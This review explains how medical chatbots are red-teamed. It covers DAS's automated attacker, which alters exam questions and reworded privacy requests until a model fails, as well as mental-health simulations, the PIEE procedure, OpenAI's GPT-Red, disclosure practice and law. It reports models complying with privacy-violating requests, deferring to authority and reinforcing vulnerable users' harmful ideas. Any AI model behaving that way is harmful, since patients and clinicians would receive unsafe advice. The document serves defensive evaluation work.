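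Two to four months later, the organisers ran all 32 prompts on all four models. Many failures found in GPT-4o also appeared in the other models. Many other failures didn't recur, sometimes even in the model that first produced them. The groups reported only harmful answers, so the workshop can't show how common such answers are.

### An automated search through exam questions

A test that takes 46 people an afternoon is hard to repeat for every new model. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) built a system called DAS that runs without human testers and costs roughly $35 to $40 in model fees for a full set of tests. They published the work in *Nature Health* in July 2026.

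They tested 15 models for four risks: changing a correct answer when the question changes (which they call a lack of robustness), privacy breaches, bias, and hallucination. The models were GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro; DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B; and two medical models, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1. They tested a sixteenth, o3-mini, only for robustness. Nearly all the models date from the first half of 2025, so are now several generations old.

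The robustness test began with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median score was 86%. For each model, Pan and colleagues took 100 questions the model had answered correctly and let an attacker alter them in six ways. The table shows what each change does, the share of altered questions that physicians found valid, and how closely the team thinks the change resembles something that could happen in practice.

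| Change | What it does | Valid | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the right option with "None of the options are correct" | About 100% | Low |
| Question inversion | Asks which options are *not* right | 96% | Low |
| Choice expansion | Adds plausible wrong options, for eight or nine in all | 86% | Low |
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant remark | About 100% | Medium |
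| Cognitive bait | Adds sentences that favour a wrong option | 92% | High |
| Physiological impossibility | Makes one number impossible and adds an option to report it | 97% | High |

Two physicians checked 100 altered questions of each kind that needed checking. The figure for cognitive bait comes from a second test with open-ended questions.

The attacker is OpenAI's o3, which is also one of the targets. In each round, it reads the conversation so far and picks one change to the question or a combination. It must skip changes that don't fit, such as an impossible value in a question without numbers, and it can't use pairs that conflict, such as removing the right answer and inverting the question. It also avoids combinations that have already failed. The first three rounds use one or two changes, and the last two favour combinations. Each altered question is made from the original, so the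 wording doesn't drift further with every round. The attack ends at the first wrong answer or after five rounds.

One question asked why a man who caught gonorrhoea twice wasn't immune after the first infection. Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly through four rounds, in which the attacker tried negation, a distraction, extra options, and extra options with negation. In the fifth, the attacker added a remark about a cousin's puppy needing vaccinations and asked which explanations were *not* the best, which made four of the five options correct. The model chose only three of them, so DAS recorded a failure.

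### What the 94% measures

The median model eventually failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The average was about 91%, and the rates ranged from 69% for o4-mini to 100% for three open models. These figures don't measure how often medical chatbots give bad answers, because the attacker had several tries at each question and stopped as soon as one worked. For example, a model with a 43% chance of failing in each of five independent rounds would fail at least once 94% of the time.

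Some of the altered questions are also harder. Question inversion was the most effective single change, causing failures in 60% of cases on average. It turns a question with one right answer into one with several, and the model gets no credit unless it finds them all. A model that judges each of five options correctly 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time. Pan and colleagues conclude that models that fail such questions rely on something like memorised patterns. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that understood the medicine fairly well could also fail many of them.

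Invalid questions add to the failure count. If 4% of the altered questions had a wrong answer key, a perfect model would get at least one of them in five rounds about 18% of the time. This can't explain a failure rate of 94%, but it makes some of the failures worth reading before trusting small differences between models.

The number of rounds before a failure is more informative than the final failure rate. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 often failed at the first change, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually failed only after the attacker switched and combined methods. The results were fairly stable, with standard deviations in failure rates of 2.5 percentage points or less when the team repeated the whole test three times on three of the models.

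The second robustness test avoids several of these problems. It used 192 open-ended conversations from HealthBench and the six models that did best on them. For each conversation, the attacker picked one of the physicians' criteria that the model's answer had met, such as referring the user to an emergency department. The attacker then rewrote the prompt once to include a distraction, a misleading suggestion or an impossible value. The new answers violated the chosen criterion in 76% of cases on average, and in more than 70% for every model.

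Failures did not accumulate over rounds in this test, and Pan and colleagues consider all three changes at least moderately realistic. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 verdicts. The test is better evidence of a real weakness than the exam result, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the attacker knew which criterion to target. The attacker's changes also may not have caused every failure, since a harmless rewording might have made the model leave out advice that it had happened to include before.

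### Privacy, bias and hallucination

Most failures in the privacy test happened before any attack. The team wrote 81 requests that would break US or European privacy rules if fulfilled, for example by sharing more of a patient's record than the recipient needs. The models fulfilled 86% of them on average. A standing instruction to obey the privacy laws reduced this to 67%. The attacker then reworded the requests for only the ten models that still fulfilled less than 80% of them. These models then fulfilled 91% on average, ranging from 73% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-R1 and HuatuoGPT-o1.

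The 86% in the study's summary is therefore the rate for plain requests. It is more relevant to practice than the exam result because a busy clinician could send such a request without noticing the problem. It doesn't measure how often clinicians do so, since all 81 requests were designed as traps. GPT-4o, which judged this test, agreed with two physicians on 186 of 200 answers, and the physicians disagreed with each other on only four.

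The bias test used 415 multiple-choice questions about clinical decisions. Each model answered every question five times, and the team took the majority answer. The attacker then altered the question without changing the patient's illness, and the team recorded a failure if the majority answer changed.

| What the attacker altered | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The patient's identity, such as ethnicity or income | 24.0% |
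| The patient's language or style | 23.9% |
| The patient's emotional tone | 24.1% |
| A sentence appealing to a doctor's biases | 81.1% |

The 81% in the summary is the last of these rates. It mainly measures how easily suggestions change models' answers, since the added sentence might mention a recent case or a senior colleague's opinion. The rate for unequal treatment of patients is about 24%. This is still serious, but the attacker chose whichever identity seemed most likely to change the answer, and physicians had picked many of the questions because they were likely to expose inequity.

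A changed answer is also not always worse. Both answers could be reasonable, because the questions deliberately left out detail and some had no standard answer. Pan and colleagues are inconsistent about misleading suggestions on exam questions, describing them as highly effective in their results and as ineffective in their discussion.

For hallucination, the team made no attempt to provoke errors beyond choosing difficult prompts. They used 131 from the collection of Chang and colleagues, selected because they had drawn hallucinations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A set of language models then looked for seven kinds of error:

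- false or outdated medical facts
- wrong or invented citations
- faulty reasoning
- ignored, distorted or invented details of the case
- unsafe recommendations
- failure to follow instructions
- other inaccuracies, such as confusing sex with gender

This definition of hallucination is broad and includes answers in the wrong language and treatments that are too aggressive. False medical facts alone appeared in 29% of answers from the models the team classed as proprietary and 49% of answers from open models.

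The average hallucination rate is puzzling at first. Pan and colleagues put it at 74%, yet they give averages of 62.6% for the nine proprietary models and 72.5% for the six open ones, and an overall average can't be higher than both. Weighted by the number of models, these come to about 67%. The likely explanation is that the 74% includes the Rogan-Gladen correction for the detector's errors, which the team applied to this test. The detector caught 83.2% of the known hallucinations, and its overall accuracy implies that it passed about 80% of the good answers. The corrected rate is then

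(0.666 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.832 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.466 / 0.632, or about 74%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the good answers used to check the detector were near-ideal answers that physicians had approved. The detector would probably pass a chatbot's merely adequate answers less often. If it passed only 60% of them, the corrected rate would be about 62%. The detector was also the weakest of the study's judges, judging 81.9% of the 260 test cases correctly. A version built on Claude models agreed with physicians considerably less.

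### Failures on ordinary cases

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) estimated how models do without an attacker. They took 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties, and rewrote them so that nobody could identify the patients. They then listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, and three physicians rated how much doing each one or leaving it out would help or harm the patient. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

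One study focused on 20 recent language models, including general ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and medical ones such as MedGemma, and on four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates.

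Two models can give very different advice on the same case. In one example, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to a cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, informing her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving the next dose more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

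That answer recommended something dangerous, but more than 80% of the severe errors in the study were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. A search for harmful recommendations would miss these, and so would the pharmacy's rule for doses that are too high. The figure may be somewhat inflated, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Otherwise, the grader's scores agreed with physicians' scores about as closely as physicians' scores agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues caution that their rates apply to these cases and scoring rules and don't measure how often patients are harmed.

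A patient's outcome also depends on the doctor who reads the model's answer. In a randomised experiment, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for some of the same cases with and without access to AI. Those assigned to use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans with it than with conventional resources, but they often left out good advice the model had given, and they scored below many models working alone. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model.

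The rates of severe harm are broadly in line with those in an earlier physician-led evaluation, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which found that 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patient questions were unsafe. The two studies define harm differently and used different questions, so their ranges can't be combined. Both ranges are far below the failure rates that DAS produced.

#### When the average looks good

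Averages over many scenarios can look much better still. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested eleven models on 690 invented scenarios, covering everything from chest pain to medical billing. Many included a misleading detail, a missing fact or a change to the patient's background. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

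| Model | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.964 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.956 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.936 | 0.42 |
| CALM v2 | 0.935 | 0.19 |
| CALM v3 | 0.926 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Feier and colleagues argue that a model's lowest score and the spread of its scores matter more than its average, because one missed emergency can outweigh many good answers. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had an average close to the top but failed completely at least once. But the lowest of 690 scores comes from a single answer and could result from chance or a scoring error.

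There are other reasons for caution about the ranking. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being judged. The whole team worked for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, well behind the much older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a reason to check the scoring. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites work in which language models acting as judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, so the gap of 0.006 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 means very little.

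Human reviewers checked GPT-5's judgments of 760 answers, about 10% of the total, including all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections concerned emergencies and other dangerous situations, such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to give too much credit to answers that sounded kind but left out a necessary safety step. The reviewers also found cases in which a model changed its recommendation for no medical reason after the patient's background changed, and GPT-5 missed some of these cases.

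GPT-4o's results in three of these studies varied widely with the test. It gave inappropriate answers to 20.4% of the prompts from Chang and colleagues. When attacked by DAS, it failed on about 89% of the exam questions it had first answered correctly. In the study discussed here, it averaged 0.948. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the differences in method were much larger.

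### Conversations about mental health

All of these automated tests score single answers, even when the attacker takes several rounds to get a bad one. Some harm, though, develops over a conversation. If a user in a manic episode describes a plan to put all his savings into a new business, one encouraging reply may do little damage, but ten could help persuade him to go ahead.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes SIM-VAIL, a system for auditing chatbots. One language model plays a user with a psychological vulnerability and talks to the chatbot over several turns. According to the University of Oxford, which led the work with University College London and the UK AI Security Institute, the simulated users had depression, mania, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Their aims included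 getting the chatbot to agree with them, play down their difficulties or endorse something risky. The system scores every exchange for several kinds of clinical risk, so a tester can see where a conversation starts to go wrong.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that researchers used 30 user profiles to run 810 conversations with nine frontier chatbots, or three conversations per profile with each chatbot if they divided them evenly. They found that chatbots can reinforce harmful psychological patterns in vulnerable users.

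Unlike a wrong dose, agreement and warmth are good in most conversations, so a judge that looks only for false statements or forbidden content would probably pass many of these replies. For the same reason, a developer can't fix the problem by making the chatbot colder to everyone.

The study can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs among real users, because every simulated user had a vulnerability and some were seeking agreement with a harmful idea. Three conversations are also too few to estimate the risk for any one profile with any one chatbot. A real patient may be less consistent than a simulated user, and might change the subject, hide a symptom or stop replying.

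### Whether the altered cases resemble real ones

The physicians who checked DAS found most of its altered questions valid, but a question can have a clear right answer and still be one that no doctor would ever meet. Some of the published examples are very odd. In one, DAS added a sentence to a question about asthma, saying that the patient's cousin liked the number 13 because it brought her luck. The number matched one of the wrong options, a molecule called IL-13.

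Pan and colleagues rate that kind of distraction as moderately realistic and misleading suggestions as highly realistic. The suggestions are based on a sound idea, since doctors do hear about similar cases and get wrong advice from colleagues. But the software wrote them by pasting a wrong option into a standard sentence, so one question about a cancer drug mentions a recent patient "diagnosed with Inhibition of thymidine synthesis", which is a drug's effect, not a diagnosis. A model misled by this sentence has a weakness, but its failure on such clumsy wording is poor evidence of how it would respond to a real colleague.

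The tests that use impossible values are more convincing. In one example, the attacker changed a kidney test result from 4.2 to 420, an error that can happen when someone mistypes a decimal point. The question included an instruction to report any impossible information, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose a diagnosis instead. A hospital could use this test almost unchanged on its own records.

Wu and colleagues took more care to make their tests realistic. For each of their 100 cases, a language model proposed 20 changes, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Specialists then chose ten that would change how the case looked without changing what the doctor should do. All the models did worse on these variants, though the clinical tools' performance fell less than the general models'. These results, from cases that specialists had approved, support the main claim behind DAS that irrelevant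 details can change a model's medical advice.

Which doctors do the checking also matters, because a neurologist may not know whether a dermatologist would consider a treatment safe. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each case, at least two of them specialists, and assigned reviewers from different institutions so that the ratings wouldn't reflect only one hospital's habits. Feier and colleagues describe the AI safety experience of the three clinicians who wrote their scenarios, but not their medical fields. The DAS paper credits four team members with physician review and clinical adjudication. One works in neurosurgery and another in neuroradiology, while the exam questions range from contraception to skin disease.

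The mental-health study reports the professional backgrounds of the clinicians who validated its judge and the instructions they followed, so readers can check whether the clinicians were qualified for the task. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the right reviewer would be a pharmacist who regularly answers parents' questions. An attacker model could propose 20 versions of each question, and the pharmacist could keep the ones a parent might send.

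## Ethical, safety and legal limits on testing in medicine

The most realistic way to test the pharmacy's chatbot is to send the live service questions that parents have already asked it. But using either the parents' questions or the live service could harm the people the pharmacy is trying to protect.

### Harms that testing can cause

A parent's message may include a child's name, date of birth and illness. If a tester uses the message as a seed, the attacker model will copy those details into new prompts, the target may repeat them in its answers, and the software will store both. A run of 1,000 attempts could leave 1,000 copies, some held by the outside companies that supply the models. Pan and colleagues sorted the 81 requests in their privacy test into eight common kinds of violation. A testing team could easily commit some of these itself, for example by emailing a log to the wrong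 person or keeping it on an unprotected personal device.

The simplest safeguard is to test with invented patients. An imaginary boy who weighs 31 pounds tests the chatbot's arithmetic as well as a real one would. Real messages may be more confused and leave out more details than invented ones, so a pharmacy may still want some real examples. Its own staff should then remove identifying details before any outside model receives the text. Deleting names is often not enough, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify a child.

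Tests on a live service can affect other users. When OpenAI let GPT-Red attack the vending machine in its office, the attack cancelled another customer's order. A similar attack in a hospital might cancel a prescription. Even a test that only asks questions can disrupt a clinic. The DAS experiments used about 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) of adversarial dialogue, a volume that could slow down a small clinic's chatbot. An invented emergency could also call a nurse away from a real patient. Testers should therefore use a copy of the service that contains invented records and can't send messages or place orders.

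Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues (2025) warn in *The PIEE Cycle* that harmful material can also harm evaluators psychologically, especially those who identify with historically vulnerable or marginalised groups. In a mental-health test, a reviewer might spend hours reading conversations in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. An automatic judge reduces this reading but can't replace it, because the human reviewers in the study by Feier and colleagues made most of their corrections in safety-critical cases such as these. Employers should tell reviewers what they will see, limit their hours, offer support and let them decline a subject without giving a reason.

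#### Labels as stand-ins for patients

To test for bias, Pan and colleagues replaced the word "patient" in a doctor's note with one of 16 labels, such as "uneducated patient" or "black unhoused patient". This is easy to do and changes little else in the case, so it is a reasonable way to look for bias. But a label contains almost no information about a person's life, and a model might respond differently to the same fact in a full medical history. The list also has no labels for age or disability.

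The list also has no "white patient", because the comparison was with a note that had no label. A changed answer could therefore mean that the model reacts to any unexpected label. Testers could check this by adding an irrelevant label, such as "left-handed patient", and counting how often the answer changes.

In a related test, GPT-4o rewrote patients' words in African American English. If its version is a caricature, the test doesn't measure how the target responds to real speakers, and training on the results may make the target worse at understanding them. People who speak the dialect should check the rewritten messages. Clinicians should also decide in advance whether a patient's background could properly affect the advice, since some differences in treatment have medical reasons.

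#### False reassurance

A passing result can also do harm if a hospital uses it to justify less supervision. Pan and colleagues describe DAS as continuing until a model fails or "conclusively passes", but in their exam test a pass means the model withstood five rounds of six known kinds of change. They acknowledge that developers could train models to resist those particular changes. A model trained this way might pass without becoming any safer for patients.

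A report of a test that found no failures should give the model version, the date, the number of attempts and the topics not tested. A hospital should also keep its other protections. Feier and colleagues recommend limiting what a model can do without a person involved, defining its permitted uses, sending high-risk answers to staff and monitoring the model after release.

### Controls on the testing tool

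The pharmacy can build many of these safeguards into its testing software. Pan and colleagues built in some of them. Their software limits the attacker to six listed changes and forbids "freestyle" ones. In each round, the attacker records which changes it chose, a short reason and the altered question, and checks that the question still has a definite answer. A fixed list reduces the variety of failures a search can find, but it makes an unattended attacker much more predictable and lets clinicians check each kind of change before the run.

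A limit on attempts controls the cost and makes the result easier to interpret. Pan and colleagues suggest that future versions of their privacy and bias tests could keep escalating until a model fails. With no limit, nearly every model would fail eventually. Testers should choose the limit before the run and publish it with the result.

The test system needs its own accounts and invented records, with no connection to live ones. Its logs should contain enough detail to reproduce a failure, but only a few people should have access to them. The pharmacy should set a date for deleting any logs that contain patient data.

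DAS runs without human intervention, which is acceptable when the targets are models in a laboratory. But when the target is a copy of a service that patients use, a clinician should be able to stop the run. The team should agree beforehand on reasons for stopping, such as a real patient's details appearing in an answer or a message leaving the test system.

That clinician also needs some authority over the live service. Suppose the search finds on Monday that the chatbot recommends double doses when parents give weights in pounds. The testers might want until Friday to collect more examples and write a careful report, but parents will be asking the same question all week. The pharmacist should be able to turn off dosing advice on Monday while the testers keep working on the copy.

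### The PIEE cycle

Trabilsy and colleagues, mostly at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, propose a red-teaming procedure for clinicians with no training in AI. It has four phases: planning and preparation, information gathering and prompt generation, execution, and evaluation. The testing team repeats the cycle when the model or the threats to it change.

In one worked example, a 40-year-old woman with poorly controlled diabetes is about to have cosmetic surgery on her nose. Her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, is 9%, and she has been missing her medication. In the planning phase, the team decides to test whether a model will recommend postponing the operation and whether it gives too much weight to a senior doctor's opinion. The team then checks the guidelines and writes a prompt in which a senior surgeon thinks the operation can go ahead. The model replies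 that better blood sugar control would be ideal but leaves the decision to the surgeon. In the evaluation, the team finds the reply factually sound but too deferential.

This is a useful test because a junior doctor might make the same mistake. The scoring is less convincing, however. The team reports a low "true positive rate" for recognising danger, but one reply can't establish a rate. On the 1-to-5 ethics scale, 5 is the most dangerous, yet the reply receives "low ratings" for failing to put safety first, which would mean it was safe. Some of the scale's questions ask whether the model avoids harm and others whether it causes harm, so two reviewers could easily score the same reply in opposite directions. A hospital should rewrite this scale before adopting PIEE.

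The published examples also include prompts from a trainee surgeon and a medical student. The model firmly advises the trainee to postpone the operation. This doesn't clearly show that the model gives more deferential answers to senior speakers, because the trainee's prompt also proposes an unnecessary thyroid drug, which may have prompted the firm reply. A better test would change only the speaker's rank and keep the wording the same.

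Trabilsy and colleagues call PIEE conceptual and not yet validated. They describe a planned study at the Mayo Clinic, in which teams would use PIEE on existing clinical tools in three areas of medicine for three months per department. They expected the first results in late 2025. The study would count the failures found, rate their severity, measure whether reviewers agreed, and ask users whether PIEE was practical. As described, the study has no comparison group, so it could show that PIEE finds failures but not that it finds more than a hospital's usual testing does.

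The evidence for PIEE therefore consists of expert opinion and a few worked examples. PIEE's best feature is that it requires testers to decide on a purpose and gather clinical guidelines before writing prompts. Trabilsy and colleagues suggest starting with a small trial in one department, then training staff and setting up a safety committee of clinicians, informatics staff, ethicists, lawyers, patient safety officers and hospital leaders. That may be too much for a small clinic, and they acknowledge that the manual work takes considerable time and money. PIEE also leaves out administrative uses, although many of the privacy violations that Pan and colleagues tested, such as misdirected emails, could happen in office work.

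### Whether to publish the attacks

Testers disagree about how much of their work to release. Pan and colleagues published their privacy and bias questions and the code for altering prompts and judging answers, and invited others to add new kinds of attack. Zymet and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts their method share the resulting attacks only with verified safety researchers, and check a person's institution before providing trained weights. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use the harmful abilities it learned.

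The best argument for publishing a test is that outsiders can find mistakes in it only if they can examine it. A hospital can also run a published test on the model it uses instead of relying on the supplier's summary. And many medical failures are of little use to an attacker. An exam question with a distracting remark about a puppy doesn't help anyone commit a crime, and the people most at risk from a wrong dose are honest users.

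Restricting access makes more sense for a system like GPT-Red, which OpenAI says can break nearly every model it has been tested against, up to and including GPT-5.5. Anyone with a copy could use it against products that still run on those models, and OpenAI couldn't recall the copies. Few attackers have the computing power to build an equivalent. Publishing a test can also spoil it, since developers may train their models on the questions.

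The restriction that Zymet and colleagues recommend would probably achieve less, because the requests and tactics they used are already public and the trained part of their system is small and cheap to reproduce. Withholding the weights would still delay someone without the equipment to train them.

Under a graded approach to release, a team could immediately publish its definition of failure, its methods, its judge's error rates, the overall results and harmless examples. It could release most failing prompts once the developer had fixed the fault or a deadline had passed. It would share prompts that draw out patient records only with verified researchers. The owner of a trained attacker model would keep it and could run it for others on request.

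OpenAI already does some of this. Its announcement of GPT-Red includes an attack that worked on GPT-5.1 but failed on GPT-5.6. In a separate project on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed.

Under graded access, companies may favour people they know. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. They also warn that too much caution about sharing findings makes research harder to reproduce and delays public warnings. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce these problems.

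Releasing test materials is the better default in medicine, except for trained attacker models and prompts that could expose patients' records. A team that wants to withhold an ordinary wrong-dose question should have to explain how releasing it would help an attacker.

### Reporting a failure to the developer

If a nurse with no connection to the pharmacy discovers the fault with pounds, she should tell the pharmacy first, because it can stop the bad advice immediately. If the fault comes from the underlying model, she or the pharmacy should also tell the model's developer, since other companies' chatbots may have the same fault.

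Finding the right form for reporting an AI fault can be difficult. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that many researchers didn't know about the ones run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some forms accept only security vulnerabilities, which don't include errors such as a wrong dose. OpenAI has separate forms for vulnerabilities and for unsafe content. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, though anonymity may matter to a nurse who fears for her job. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

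The nurse's report should include the same evidence as the pharmacy's own failure report, and say how she reached the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, the route to it (such as a website or another company's app) and the user's location, which can determine which local laws apply. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave these details to an open text box. The nurse should use an invented child in her example and say whether she knows of anyone who followed the advice. A known injury makes the report an *incident*, which is more urgent than a *hazard* that could lead to an incident.

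Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce the work of reporting faults. It has six required fields, shows further questions only when relevant, and can send one report to several developers and public databases. Users can also download the report and send it themselves. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and had security researchers try the form with real faults they had found earlier. A common form would be especially useful when one fault affects several models, because the organisations that receive reports don't normally pass them on.

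In her report, the nurse should propose a date for publishing her findings and ask for a reply. A delay gives the developer time to fix the model, but it should be short if the model is still giving parents dangerous dosing advice. If the developer doesn't respond, she can warn people about weights in pounds without publishing a collection of prompts.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Outside testers who report a fault may be admitting that they broke the developer's terms of service. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on that work, reports that none of the seven developers examined gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

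US law only partly protects researchers who test language models. In 2022, the Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and because it covers testing for security flaws, it may not apply to someone testing whether a model gives wrong drug doses. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office did not grant AI research an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks. Researchers may also face claims under the main US anti-hacking law.

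A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Under the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, companies would make a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts. To prevent criminals from claiming the same protection, universities or charities could approve researchers' accounts, or companies could give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal. Researchers would in return have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

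*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports similar conditions and opposes blanket immunity. It would require researchers to show that they had followed the rules, and a court or other body could rule on this after a dispute arose. That would discourage abuse, but a cautious nurse might still avoid testing because she couldn't be certain in advance that she would be protected.

Companies can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched a standard set of authorisations and protections for this purpose, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. A model developer's permission to test its model does not authorise anyone to test a pharmacy's chatbot, and neither company can waive a patient's privacy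 rights. An outside tester should therefore get written permission from every company whose system the test will reach.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Privacy law limits the data testers may use. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers most healthcare providers, including pharmacies, and the companies that handle patient data for them. A pharmacy that sends identifiable messages to an outside model supplier for testing generally needs a contract requiring the supplier to protect them. Pan and colleagues describe data as de-identified only after 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, dates and locations, have been removed. HIPAA also accepts data as de-identified if a qualified expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

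The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection. Replacing a name with a code doesn't make data anonymous for an organisation that holds the key to the code. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing health data, although Pan and colleagues imply that any processing requires the patient's consent. A tester has to limit the data to what the test needs, whichever ground it uses. Using wholly invented patients avoids most of these problems under both laws.

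How the rules for medical products apply to software depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. In the US and the EU, software intended to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, while a general chatbot may not. US law exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can independently review the reasons for its advice, but this exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could therefore regulate a chatbot that calculates a child's dose for a parent. A study that exposes patients to an experimental version may also need approval from an ethics committee.

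The EU AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software used in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Under the 2024 text of the Act, this class also includes systems that prioritise emergency patients and AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

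The table separates binding law from advice and shows what each has to do with adversarial testing.

| Source | Status | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA and GDPR | Binding | Not specifically required. They govern the data used, and GDPR expects regular testing of security measures where appropriate. |
| US medical device law | Binding | Not specifically required. Makers must meet the safety and effectiveness rules for their type of device. |
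| FDA guidance | Advice | Recommends attempts to break into a device as part of cybersecurity testing. |
| EU medical device regulation | Binding | Not specifically required. Makers must verify and validate their software and evaluate the clinical evidence. |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, but not yet in application | Not specifically required. Systems must resist inputs designed to cause mistakes. |
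| AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Binding since August 2025 | Required of the model's developer. |
| World Health Organization guidance on large models, 2024 | Advice | Recommends that governments require independent audits after large-scale release. |

The one explicit requirement applies to developers of the most capable general models, who must look for large-scale risks, including risks to public health. Enforcement began in August 2026. A developer could meet the requirement without asking the model about a child who weighs 31 pounds, and it doesn't apply to a pharmacy that only builds a chatbot on such a model. None of the sources in the table specifically requires the pharmacy to run its own adversarial search, although such a search could help it meet a general duty to test a medical device.
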